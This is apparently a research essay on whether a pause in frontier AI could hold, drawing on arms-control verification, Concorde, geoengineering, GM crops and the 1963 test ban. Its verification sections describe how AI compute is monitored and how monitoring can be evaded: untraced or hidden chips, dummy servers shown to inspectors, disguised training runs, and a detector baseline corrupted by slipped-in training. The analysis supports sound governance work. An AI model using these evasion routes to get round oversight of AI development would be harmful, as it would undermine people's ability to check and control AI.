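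In Iraq after 1991, the office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to overthrow him, so inspections could also put him in danger. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. Neutral inspectors are supposed to avoid endangering a leader by reporting only whether the state complies, but the CIA had reportedly infiltrated the UN teams in Iraq.

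Negotiators eased the trade-off in the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The eventual treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. For example, a sensor at a missile factory revealed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, but nothing about the other missiles. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. How severe the trade-off is therefore depends partly on politics and on the design of inspection equipment, and can change within a few years.

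### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

An inspector may find the equipment and still not know whether anyone is breaking the rules, because most technologies have both military and civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts 24 arms technologies, some in more than one period, by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more unrelated secrets an inspection might expose.

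| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: limits that satellites could check | Warships, aircraft, artillery: limits with no inspectors, or with tight restrictions on them |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

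Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that have many uses and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Checking compliance for these technologies requires inspections so close that they would reveal too many secrets. Of the five technologies they place in the dead zone, only biotechnology has a treaty.

A technology can become easier or harder to monitor over time. A proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964, when the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for missiles as for spacecraft. A few years later the missiles were in underground silos, and the superpowers agreed to limits without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe say that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognise. Both probably helped. The difference matters for AI because better sensors might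 not be enough if forbidden and permitted work look alike from outside.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". But their argument is about separating military AI from civilian AI, which a pause in frontier development wouldn't need to do. It could forbid all training above a certain size, whatever its purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles instead of trying to distinguish army lorries from civilian ones. That ban would have been easy to check, but the economic loss would have been enormous. A ban on all large training runs would also make violations easier to detect while giving up more of the technology's benefits, though people could keep using existing models.

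A ban on large AI training runs can at least be clear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes forbidding training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requiring approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². An inspector can apply a numerical limit much more easily than a rule against "dangerous AI", but nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous.

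### Germ weapons and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that supposedly did civilian research. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments suspected cheating but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

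Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, members declare their stocks and factories. Inspectors from a permanent organisation in The Hague check the declarations, visit civilian chemical plants and watch the weapons being destroyed. In 2023, the United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks, which had totalled more than 70,000 tonnes worldwide.

This evidence for inspections is weaker than it looks, because the treaties also differ in other ways. A chemical arsenal weighs thousands of tonnes and takes years to replace, while a germ programme can regrow its stock from a small sample. Vaynman and Volpe add that chemical weapons have only a minor role in armed forces, so inspectors see few other military secrets. The chemical industry did have secrets, and it pressed for limits on what inspectors could do. Timing also helped, because the Soviet Union had accepted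 foreign inspectors at its missile sites before negotiators finished the chemical treaty. Inspections were therefore easier to agree on for chemical weapons than for biological ones, and would also have worked better.

Even inspectors might not have caught the Soviet programme. UN teams in Iraq had far more power than any treaty gives inspectors, yet Iraq hid most of its biological programme from them for years. Coe and Vaynman credit its exposure to the defection of Saddam's son-in-law after a family quarrel. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have had failures too. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stock, but investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

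The Soviet case shows that a state can sign a ban and still run an enormous forbidden programme for nearly two decades. The chemical weapons treaty shows that rivals can verify the destruction of the weapons they declare, but not that they can verify the absence of undeclared ones. Both lessons carry over to AI. Chips resemble a chemical stockpile because they are bulky and hard to replace, so inspectors can count them. A trained model is more like a germ culture because anyone who keeps one copy can make as many as they like.

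### Finding the data centres

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into checking that known chips do only permitted work, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They think hidden chips are the weak point, because all the signs that reveal a data centre get weaker as the site gets smaller. They measure size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 AI chip.

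| Size in H100-equivalents | Power use | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment far too large for an ordinary building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Rooftop chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing: the site fits in a 12-metre container |

Satellite images reliably reveal data centres of about 10 megawatts or more, according to a single study whose classifier found every one above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller ones. A steady load of 10 megawatts also stands out in electricity records, but this is of limited help because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads.

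Chips can also be traced through sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably reduce the number of untraced chips to roughly a million. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so a single actor could still train one if it gathered enough of the untraced chips in one place. Hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule it out.

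Frontier training is only just large enough to detect, and training a model as capable as today's will get harder to detect as compute requirements fall. Scher and colleagues want to allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents in any one place outside monitored sites, about 1/600 of what satellites can reliably detect. They would rely on intelligence agencies, compulsory reporting, whistleblowers and surprise inspections to find what satellites miss.

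Some methods of tracing chips already exist because the United States restricts chip exports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates on-site inspections and background checks on buyers as established. In a promising newer method, the chip responds to signals from servers at known locations. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick response shows that the chip is near the server. Avellar and Grunewald think this method could be working within about a year, though it would reveal little about chips still in a warehouse.

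Smugglers can also deceive on-site inspectors. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The indictment alleges that they set up dummy servers with copied serial numbers for inspectors to find, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether the machines work.

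### Finding out what the chips are doing

Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know whether its chips are training a forbidden model or serving an existing one to customers. Someone with full access to the software could usually tell, but could also see the developer's methods, its customers' data and perhaps the model's weights. No company would want a rival to have that access, and no government would allow it in a military data centre. Most proposals are therefore designed, like the missile sensor, to answer one narrow question while revealing as little else as possible.

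*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest plan, with six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep trustworthy records of what they have run | Some features are common, but not yet secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs new equipment and methods |
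| Physical sensors | Sensors measure power use, and trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work | Small prototypes |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can safely report violations | Nearly ready |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Precedents exist |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | In use for other purposes |

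Having six layers helps because a cheat has to get past all of them. If each layer had only a 30% chance of catching a violation, and they worked independently, all six would miss it about 12% of the time. But three of the layers depend on people talking, and a small, loyal team could defeat all three at once. Baker and colleagues say that nobody knows how well these would work. They also expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until much more research and testing is done.

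Some of that research has since appeared, mostly as prototypes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a way to record all data entering and leaving a cluster, which inspectors could later compare with the operator's declarations. The sensors are further along. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia chip. Training, unlike serving, includes a step that updates the model's parameters, and this step changes the current in a recognisable way. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. When they disguised the training in four ways, the software still detected at least 99% of it in three cases. In the fourth it detected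 48–88%, which an extra rule raised to at least 98%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used software that learned what permitted work looks like and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the recording it learns from must be honest, because if the operator slips some training into it, the software can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong.

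These results are impressive for one chip, but false alarms would add up in a data centre. With 100,000 chips, one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean over 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could look for simultaneous alarms on many chips, since a large training run uses thousands together, but nobody has shown that this works. Kimpson's test model was thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and both experiments used ordinary fine-tuning. Frontier developers now do much of their training by having the model attempt practice tasks, which looks more like running it for users.

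Research ideas are harder to check than chips. Barnett suggests regular interviews with researchers, which a state could refuse for its classified programmes. If AI systems do the research, inspectors would have to watch what people use them for. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes software that scans prompts and answers for forbidden work, but notes that this would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster, because running a model takes so few chips. Copies of finished weights are even harder to check, because there is no known way to prove that none are left.

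### Whether inspectors have enough leverage

Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, doubts that any of this can give inspectors the leverage they have over nuclear programmes. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that a bomb needs rare materials and visible plants, while AI needs data, algorithms, computing power and talent, which are spread across the world economy. Amir writes that "you cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor." As evidence, Amir points out that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone within a year of the United States tightening its chip controls.

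Amir prefers rules on how states use AI, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force, because each side has its own reasons to follow them. Vaynman and Volpe also prefer limits on behaviour for technologies in the dead zone, though they admit that other states can then respond only after the damage is done. That would be a serious drawback if a single system could cause a catastrophe.

The best reply to Amir is that the chip bottleneck gives inspectors something physical to control. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new AI chip into a monitored data centre. If monitoring there failed, inspectors could have the power cut and check that it stayed off. The Huawei phone is weaker evidence than it seems. A rival can get around export controls by learning to make its own chips, but verification still works if inspectors can count those chips, and SMIC's factories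 are publicly known. The phone does show that Western suppliers' cooperation wouldn't be enough. China would have to open its own factories to inspection, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside whether any government would agree to that.

If governments tracked all new chips, they would have to search for hidden existing chips only once, when the agreement began. But any chips they missed would become more dangerous as algorithms improved, so governments would also have to slow research into algorithms, which is much harder to verify than the number of chips.

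## How much benefit is given up, and who gives it up

The more companies or governments could gain from a forbidden technology, the more closely others have to watch them. But their gain can be far smaller than the technology's value to the world, so a refusal can be easy to maintain even when humanity gives up a large benefit.

### What tempts an actor

Suppose that a technology would bring the world benefits worth *V* a year, that one actor could capture a share *s* of them, and that building and running it would cost that actor *C* a year. The actor refrains if

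*sV* − *C* < *P* + *H*

The left side is the actor's expected private gain, which it forgoes by refusing. On the right, *P* is the expected penalty, the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity. Punishment includes fines, sanctions and lost customers. *H* is how much the actor itself minds the harm to others, which is zero for an actor that doesn't care.

Some invented figures show how a technology worth a trillion dollars a year can fail to tempt a company:

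| Actor | Benefit to the world | Share captured | Cost | Private gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that cools the planet | $1,000 billion | 0.1% | $5 billion | −$4 billion |
| Large country that cools the planet | $1,000 billion | 2% | $5 billion | $15 billion |
| Company that sells an ordinary product | $200 billion | 5% | $5 billion | $5 billion |

People who don't pay get the same cooling as people who do, so the first company would lose money and no ban is needed to stop it. The country would hold back only if the expected penalty and its concern for others together exceeded $15 billion. The company with the ordinary product is also tempted to go ahead, although its product is worth only a fifth as much to the world.

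In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2% of the value of their innovations as profit, while most of the rest went to consumers. So when a technology is refused, society usually loses much more than the company developing it.

The people who make the decision may also gain nothing either way. AI Impacts estimates that the lack of human challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines cost the world $1 trillion to $10 trillion and led to 100,000 to a million deaths. Yet it doubts that vaccine makers could have captured much of that value, since demand would have been nearly as high two months later. The ethics boards that approve medical trials had even less reason to hurry, because people blame a board if a volunteer dies but hardly ever thank it for lives saved by an earlier vaccine.

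### Supersonic airliners

In the 1960s, Britain and France, the Soviet Union and the United States all set out to build a supersonic airliner. A British government committee concluded in 1962 that Concorde, the Anglo-French aircraft, was unlikely to make money. The committee still thought the project worth considering, because everyone else was going supersonic and Britain might be shut out of the market. At Britain's request, the treaty with France imposed heavy penalties on either country if it cancelled. The two governments agreed to this before anyone knew what the aircraft would cost.

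The American project depended on public money too. Airlines ordered 122 aircraft, according to HistoryLink, but Boeing's first design proved too heavy and complex. In March 1971, the House voted 215 to 204 to stop funding the project, and the Senate did the same a week later, 51 to 46. The sum at stake was $134 million for two prototypes, according to *SST*, a voting record from the environmental group League of Conservation Voters (LCV). *Senate Defeats SST*, a news report from the next day, describes President Nixon personally lobbying undecided senators until the vote. Two months later, the Senate voted 58 to 37 to remove another $85.3 million for the aircraft from a separate bill, as Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54* records.

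Boeing could have continued the aircraft with its own money, since Congress had not forbidden it. It gave up instead, which suggests that it expected too small a return once it had to pay the full cost itself. Ending the project still hurt some people. HistoryLink puts the layoffs at 7,500, at a time when the industry was already in recession.

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred civil supersonic flight over land without special permission, which it has granted only four times. DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026) attributes the ban to public objections to the sonic booms of test flights. By 1973 the United States had no supersonic airliner of its own to protect, so the ban mostly hurt British and French manufacturers, who had no vote in American elections.

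Concorde was already in commercial trouble. Airlines held 74 options on the aircraft when it first flew in 1969, but Pan Am and TWA dropped theirs in January 1973, shortly before the ban took effect. The airlines had known for some time that a ban was likely, and the prospect may have influenced their decision. But a full Concorde burned nearly three times as much fuel per passenger mile as a full Boeing 747, and oil prices jumped later in 1973. The programme had cost £1.5 billion to £2.1 billion by 1976, compared with a first estimate of £70 million. Only British Airways and Air France bought Concordes, seven each, and flew them until 2003.

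The overland ban is therefore a weak example of refusing a tempting technology. A few airlines and manufacturers wanted what it forbade, but they would probably have gained little from it at the fuel prices that followed.

The ban on supersonic flight has begun to weaken now that companies want to build supersonic aircraft again. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it. In July 2026, the FAA proposed allowing supersonic flights whose boom raises the air pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. The Department of Transportation justifies the change by citing quieter technology, flight techniques that keep the boom from reaching the ground, and greater interest in supersonic flight. The ban still stands, and the FAA hopes to finish the new rules by mid-2027, according to the FAA's *Supersonic Flight*.

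The old refusal lasted more than fifty years, and for most of that time few manufacturers had much reason to challenge it. Its recent history suggests that a refusal supported mainly by low private gain lasts only as long as the gain stays low. Engineers can undermine such a refusal by making the technology more profitable or less harmful.

### Solar geoengineering

Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth for a year or two by putting sulphur into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny particles that reflect sunlight. Aircraft could release particles to do the same. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year directly and bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, mostly by avoiding damage from climate change. It might also cost up to about $100 billion a year indirectly, through reduced solar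 power output and possibly poorer harvests.

Hardly any single actor could collect those trillions. AI Impacts considers several candidates. A coastal city might lose more to flooding than the whole scheme would cost, but it could build sea walls for the same money or less. The largest oil companies made $10 billion to $25 billion a year in profit, and might want to cool the planet to protect their market. But the scheme could take much of that profit, and they might lose important markets in a public backlash. AI Impacts considers large countries the most likely to go ahead, and estimates that each would gain about $10 billion a year on net.

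That last figure may be too low. AI Impacts infers it from what countries already spend on climate policy and expect to gain from it. If a country received a tenth of a global benefit of $1 trillion, it would gain $100 billion, many times the direct cost. In *Geoengineering*, the economist Gernot Wagner argues that a technology this quick and cheap creates a "free driver" problem, in which one country can change everybody's climate on its own, and concludes that it will eventually be used. But a country that went ahead might be blamed for every drought and flood that followed. Its neighbours could retaliate whether or not the particles were responsible, which would add a large and unpredictable amount to the expected penalty.

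So far the refusal has mainly worked by stopping research. In September 2011, British scientists announced SPICE, a project that would have tested a balloon and hose for spraying particles. They postponed it within weeks and cancelled it the following April. Harrison thinks protest mattered only somewhat, because the project's lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent application. Protest probably mattered more for SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment. In 2021, its researchers planned a trial flight in northern Sweden that would have released no particles. Swedish environmental groups objected, as did the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people. An advisory committee put the flight on hold about a month later, and Harvard abandoned the experiment in 2024.

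Universities care about their reputations and stood to make little money from either experiment, so even modest public pressure could outweigh what they would gain. AI Impacts argues that the lack of experiments then kept governments from trying the technology, because large countries seem unwilling to do so until someone has measured its risks.

Private money is now entering the field. Make Sunsets, a small American company, launches balloons carrying sulphur dioxide and sells "Cooling Credits" to individuals and businesses. Its early flights each released less than 10 grams of sulphur. The company has 13 months of cash left, according to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026). Stardust, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, is much better funded. It is developing its own particles and wants governments as customers, according to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop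 sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026). Stardust says it is doing research, not deployment.

Selling to governments could solve the problem that made geoengineering unprofitable. A company can't charge everyone who benefits from a cooler planet, but a government can tax its citizens and pay the company. The company would then earn the contract payment instead of almost nothing.

Attitudes are changing too. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a three-day meeting in October with more than 250 participants, on a subject that most scientists and policymakers had avoided for decades. The British government's research agency ARIA is spending £56.8 million on climate cooling, including a few small outdoor experiments. Critics such as the Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group, still warn that cooling would help some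 regions and harm others, and that temperatures could rise rapidly if anyone stopped it after decades. But a company with investors to repay will probably be harder to discourage than a university department.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified crops reached Europe in 1996, in the same month that the British government admitted that mad cow disease could probably infect people. Between 1996 and 1999, public opposition to the crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. All the major British supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products, and several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved. In June 1999, enough governments refused to approve new modified crops to block approvals for about five years, which amounted to a moratorium although no law declared one.

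The seed companies had a lot to lose. World sales of modified seed had grown from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and the best-known seller, the American company Monsanto, was worth over $25 billion on the stock market. But the crops offered little to shoppers, whose opinion was the one that mattered in Europe. Resistance to insects and weedkillers saved farmers money and work, while food prices hardly changed. Europeans were much more willing to accept genetic engineering in medicine, where they could benefit themselves. Diabetics, for example, had been injecting insulin made by modified bacteria since the 1980s.

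European farmers gave up some income by growing few genetically modified crops. In 2018 they grew them on about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Park, McFarlane and colleagues (2011), in *The impact of the EU regulatory constraint of transgenic crops on farm income*, estimated that growing modified crops where they were useful would raise farmers' margins by €443 million to €929 million a year, well under 1% of the value of European farm output. Europe still used the technology, because it went on importing modified soya for animal feed.

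Some of the people who lost out had no say in the decision. During a famine in 2002, Zambia turned away genetically modified maize sent as food aid, partly because it feared losing exports to Europe. Estimates of European farm income leave out Africans who might have benefited from crops suited to local conditions, and European voters had little reason to think about them.

The EU has since started to treat newer methods more leniently. Gene editing can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the rules on modified crops if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. They kept the stricter rules for plants that tolerate weedkillers. Supporters promise crops that survive drought and disease, and hotter summers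 have made such crops more valuable to European farmers. As with supersonic flight, pressure to relax the refusal grew when the technology seemed more useful and less dangerous than before.

### Whether people refuse only what they hardly want

These cases lend some support to Anders Sandberg's explanation that the cloning ban worked because hardly anyone wanted to clone people. A sceptic could go further and claim that societies refuse only things they can easily do without. If so, we could learn nothing from past refusals about a technology as desirable as AI.

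This claim can easily become circular, because one can always take a refusal as evidence that nobody wanted the technology very much. A fairer test is to look at what people did in places that didn't refuse it. American farmers planted modified crops on tens of millions of hectares, so the crops were valuable to farmers, but Europe refused them. France built dozens of nuclear power plants while Italy gave up on them, and AI Impacts estimates that forgoing nuclear power costs $1 billion to $10 billion a year and thousands of lives. There is less evidence that supersonic airliners were valuable, since only two Western airlines ever flew one. Geoengineering can't be tested this way yet.

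Nuclear weapons are the best counterexample. Pakistan and North Korea made great sacrifices to get them, while other states with similar reasons to want a bomb went without one. For the states that went without, the superpowers' threats raised the right side of the inequality, and the superpowers' protection and supply controls lowered the left.

People do sometimes refuse what they badly want, though the sceptic is right that such refusals need much more support. The civilian examples also involve fairly small sums. Where AI Impacts can identify who lost by refusing, they usually lost billions or tens of billions of dollars a year.

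### What AI developers and governments would give up

AI companies can collect a good part of their technology's value by charging people to use it. Fortune (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped*, Benjamin Todd (2026) counted $100 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together by July, though the two companies have not always counted sales through partners in the same way.

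The companies expect to earn far more later. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Investors who cover these losses are betting largely on models that don't exist yet, and a pause would delay those models.

Spending on data centres is larger still. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI, and plan to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026. By late October, these four and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026). That is over a hundred times what Concorde cost in today's money, though the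 count includes energy contracts, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

The $3 trillion measures what the companies have committed to spend, not what they would lose by pausing. They could still use the data centres to run existing models. But they made these commitments expecting rapid growth, and would owe much of the money even without it. Long leases make it more expensive to stop, as the cancellation clause in the Concorde treaty did. They also give landlords, lenders and power companies a reason to oppose a pause.

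Governments have military reasons to keep developing frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. The test had no active defenders and gave the models some extra access by mistake, so real networks may be harder. Still, an army or spy agency would badly want such a tool, and would not want its rival to have a better one. This benefit is hard to quantify, but Scharre and Lamberth found in their review of arms control that military value counts most when states decide whether to give up a weapon.

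The medical gains could be enormous and would go mostly to patients. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. Developers also promise new drugs and cures. As with the Covid vaccines, delay would harm patients even if no company lost much revenue, because people would die waiting for a cure that arrived two years late.

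The benefits of AI become harder to give up every year as people come to depend on it. More than a billion people now use AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) reports a survey of 637 American and British scientists, nearly half of whom used it every day. A government that withdrew AI now would disrupt work that people have reorganised around it, whereas Europeans in 1999 could refuse genetically modified crops without changing what they ate.

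The loss from pausing frontier AI would also fall on domestic companies rather than foreign ones. When the United States banned supersonic flight over land, most of the loss fell on foreign manufacturers. If the American government paused frontier AI, it would restrain some of its own most valuable companies, and the Chinese government would face the same problem with its leading developers. Frontier AI meets the condition of modest forgone benefit less well than any of the civilian technologies above.

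### Giving up existing models or only faster progress

A pause would cost much less than giving up AI altogether, because people could keep using the models they have. Suppose that existing models are worth *E* a year to society, that better ones would eventually raise this to *F* a year, and that a pause delays the whole climb from *E* to *F* by *T* years. The total loss, without discounting later years, is

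*T* × (*F* − *E*)

If people also had to give up existing models during those years, the loss would be *T* × *F*. With invented values of $1 trillion a year for *E*, $5 trillion a year for *F* and two years for *T*, the pause costs $8 trillion and the complete withdrawal costs $10 trillion. Keeping existing models reduces the loss by only a fifth in this example, because most of the value would come from future models.

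But the timing of the loss is very different. If the benefits would have climbed steadily over eight years, society loses only $1 trillion during the two-year pause, compared with $3 trillion during a withdrawal. The other $7 trillion is spread over the eight years after the pause ends, when AI is always two years behind where it would have been. Voters would immediately notice losing existing models, but they would hardly notice this lag, since they would still have every product they were used to.

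The formula assumes that progress restarts where it stopped and continues at the old speed. If researchers kept finding better methods during the pause, developers could catch up quickly afterwards and the loss would be smaller. *F* is a benefit only if the future models turn out to be safe.

A developer's loss depends on who else pauses. If it stops alone, its customers can move to a rival with a better model, so it may lose existing revenue as well as future growth. If all developers stop, it keeps most of its customers and saves the money it would have spent on training the next model. A general pause could therefore improve its cash flow for a while, though its investors would probably still object because they paid for growth.

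A company that broke a general pause would have the only new model on the market, so the temptation to cheat would be strong. If a company expected $50 billion from a forbidden model and had a 50% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $100 billion to deter it, unless the company also cared about the harm. Few companies could pay such a fine, so a government would need other penalties, such as seizing chips or imprisoning executives.

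Dangerous AI also differs from most of the historical cases because the harm could fall on whoever builds it. A company might expect to gain $100 billion from a model but lose things it values at $5 trillion in a catastrophe. If it thinks the model adds more than a 2% chance of that catastrophe, self-interest alone should stop it from building the model. The risk to the developer could outweigh even AI's very large private gains, but only if the developer believes that stopping would reduce the danger. If it expects a rival to build an equally dangerous model anyway, it gives up the $100 billion and is hardly any safer.

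## Whether the harm can be seen and traced to its source

A technology that earns its developers billions can still lose public support if people see it hurting someone. But many technologies have hurt people for decades without any government stopping them, because several things have to happen before harm leads to a refusal:

- someone notices the harm
- someone measures it, well enough to rule out bad luck
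- the evidence points to one cause
- the cause leads to someone whom a government, a court or the public can tell to stop
- people remember the harm long enough to make a rule and keep it

The weakest of these links matters most. Suppose the links are independent, four have a 90% chance of holding, and the fifth has a 20% chance. The whole chain then has about a 13% chance of holding. Making the four strong links certain would raise this only to 20%, while raising the weak one to 80% would bring it to about 52%.

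Harm that takes years to appear may go unnoticed until millions of people depend on its cause. Smoking usually takes decades to cause lung cancer, and by the time researchers made a convincing case against cigarettes in 1950, most British men smoked.

Harm spread thinly across a population is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. In a country where 500,000 people die of cancer each year, chance alone typically moves the total by about 700, the square root of 500,000. If a pollutant killed another 200 people a year across the country, nobody could tell from the national figures, but the same 200 deaths in one small town would cause a scandal within months.

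When a harm has several possible causes, everyone responsible for one of them can blame the others. Even when the cause is well understood, it may not be traceable to anyone in particular. Scientists know that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, but billions of people burn them.

Governments can also deliberately hide the link between a harm and its source. In 1957, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a secret Soviet plant in the Urals. The authorities evacuated about 10,000 people and kept the accident secret, so one of the worst nuclear accidents in history had almost no effect on public opinion of nuclear energy.

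### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Wind carried radioactive ash to inhabited atolls to the east, where people suffered burns and lost their hair. The Americans took two to three days to evacuate them.

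The ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese tuna boat outside the danger zone the Americans had announced. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. The head of the American atomic energy agency suggested that the boat had been inside the zone, but Japanese scientists had samples of the ash, and its composition proved that it came from the bomb. By the following year, about a third of Japan's population had signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

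Fallout also reached people thousands of kilometres away, in amounts too small to feel. One of its ingredients, strontium-90, falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in growing bones and teeth, because the body treats it like calcium. In 1958, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began asking parents for their children's baby teeth, and eventually collected about 320,000. Louise Reiss, the doctor who ran the survey, reported in *Science* in 1961 that strontium-90 had risen steadily in children born during the 1950s. Later results showed about 50 times as much in children born in 1963 as in those born in 1950.

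The teeth were evidence of exposure, not of illness, and no doctor could show that fallout had caused a particular child's leukaemia. A much later American government study estimated roughly 11,000 extra cancer deaths in the United States over half a century, or about 200 a year, which is too few for anyone to have seen in the national figures. But parents could understand what the survey had found, and it could be traced to a few governments. Strontium-90 has practically no natural source, so any in a tooth almost certainly came from a nuclear test, and only four governments had carried out tests by 1961.

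Alarm about fallout took a long time to change policy. American nuclear tests rose from 6 in 1954 to 77 in 1958. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then paused testing for nearly three years, but testing resumed, and they did not sign a treaty until August 1963. Kennedy urged Americans to support the treaty, telling them that the harm to children was "not a statistical issue", though he conceded that the number harmed might seem statistically small.

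The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 outlawed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris left the country, partly because the superpowers could not agree on inspections to tell small explosions from earthquakes. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, since neither had signed. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out about twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, nearly all underground.

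So the superpowers gave up the tests that did visible harm and kept the rest. Parents who had worried about milk had much less reason to fear explosions deep under Nevada, and public pressure for a complete ban faded. AI Impacts suggests that test bans still helped keep weapons from growing more powerful, since the largest bomb ever exploded dates from 1961. More accurate missiles probably also helped, by reducing the need for huge bombs.

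The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty had causes besides fallout. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers the year before, and both hoped to make it harder for other countries to build the bomb. They could also detect atmospheric tests from far away and lost little by moving their own underground. The evidence of fallout in children's teeth probably helped decide which tests the treaty would ban, but it's much less clear that it determined whether there would be a treaty.

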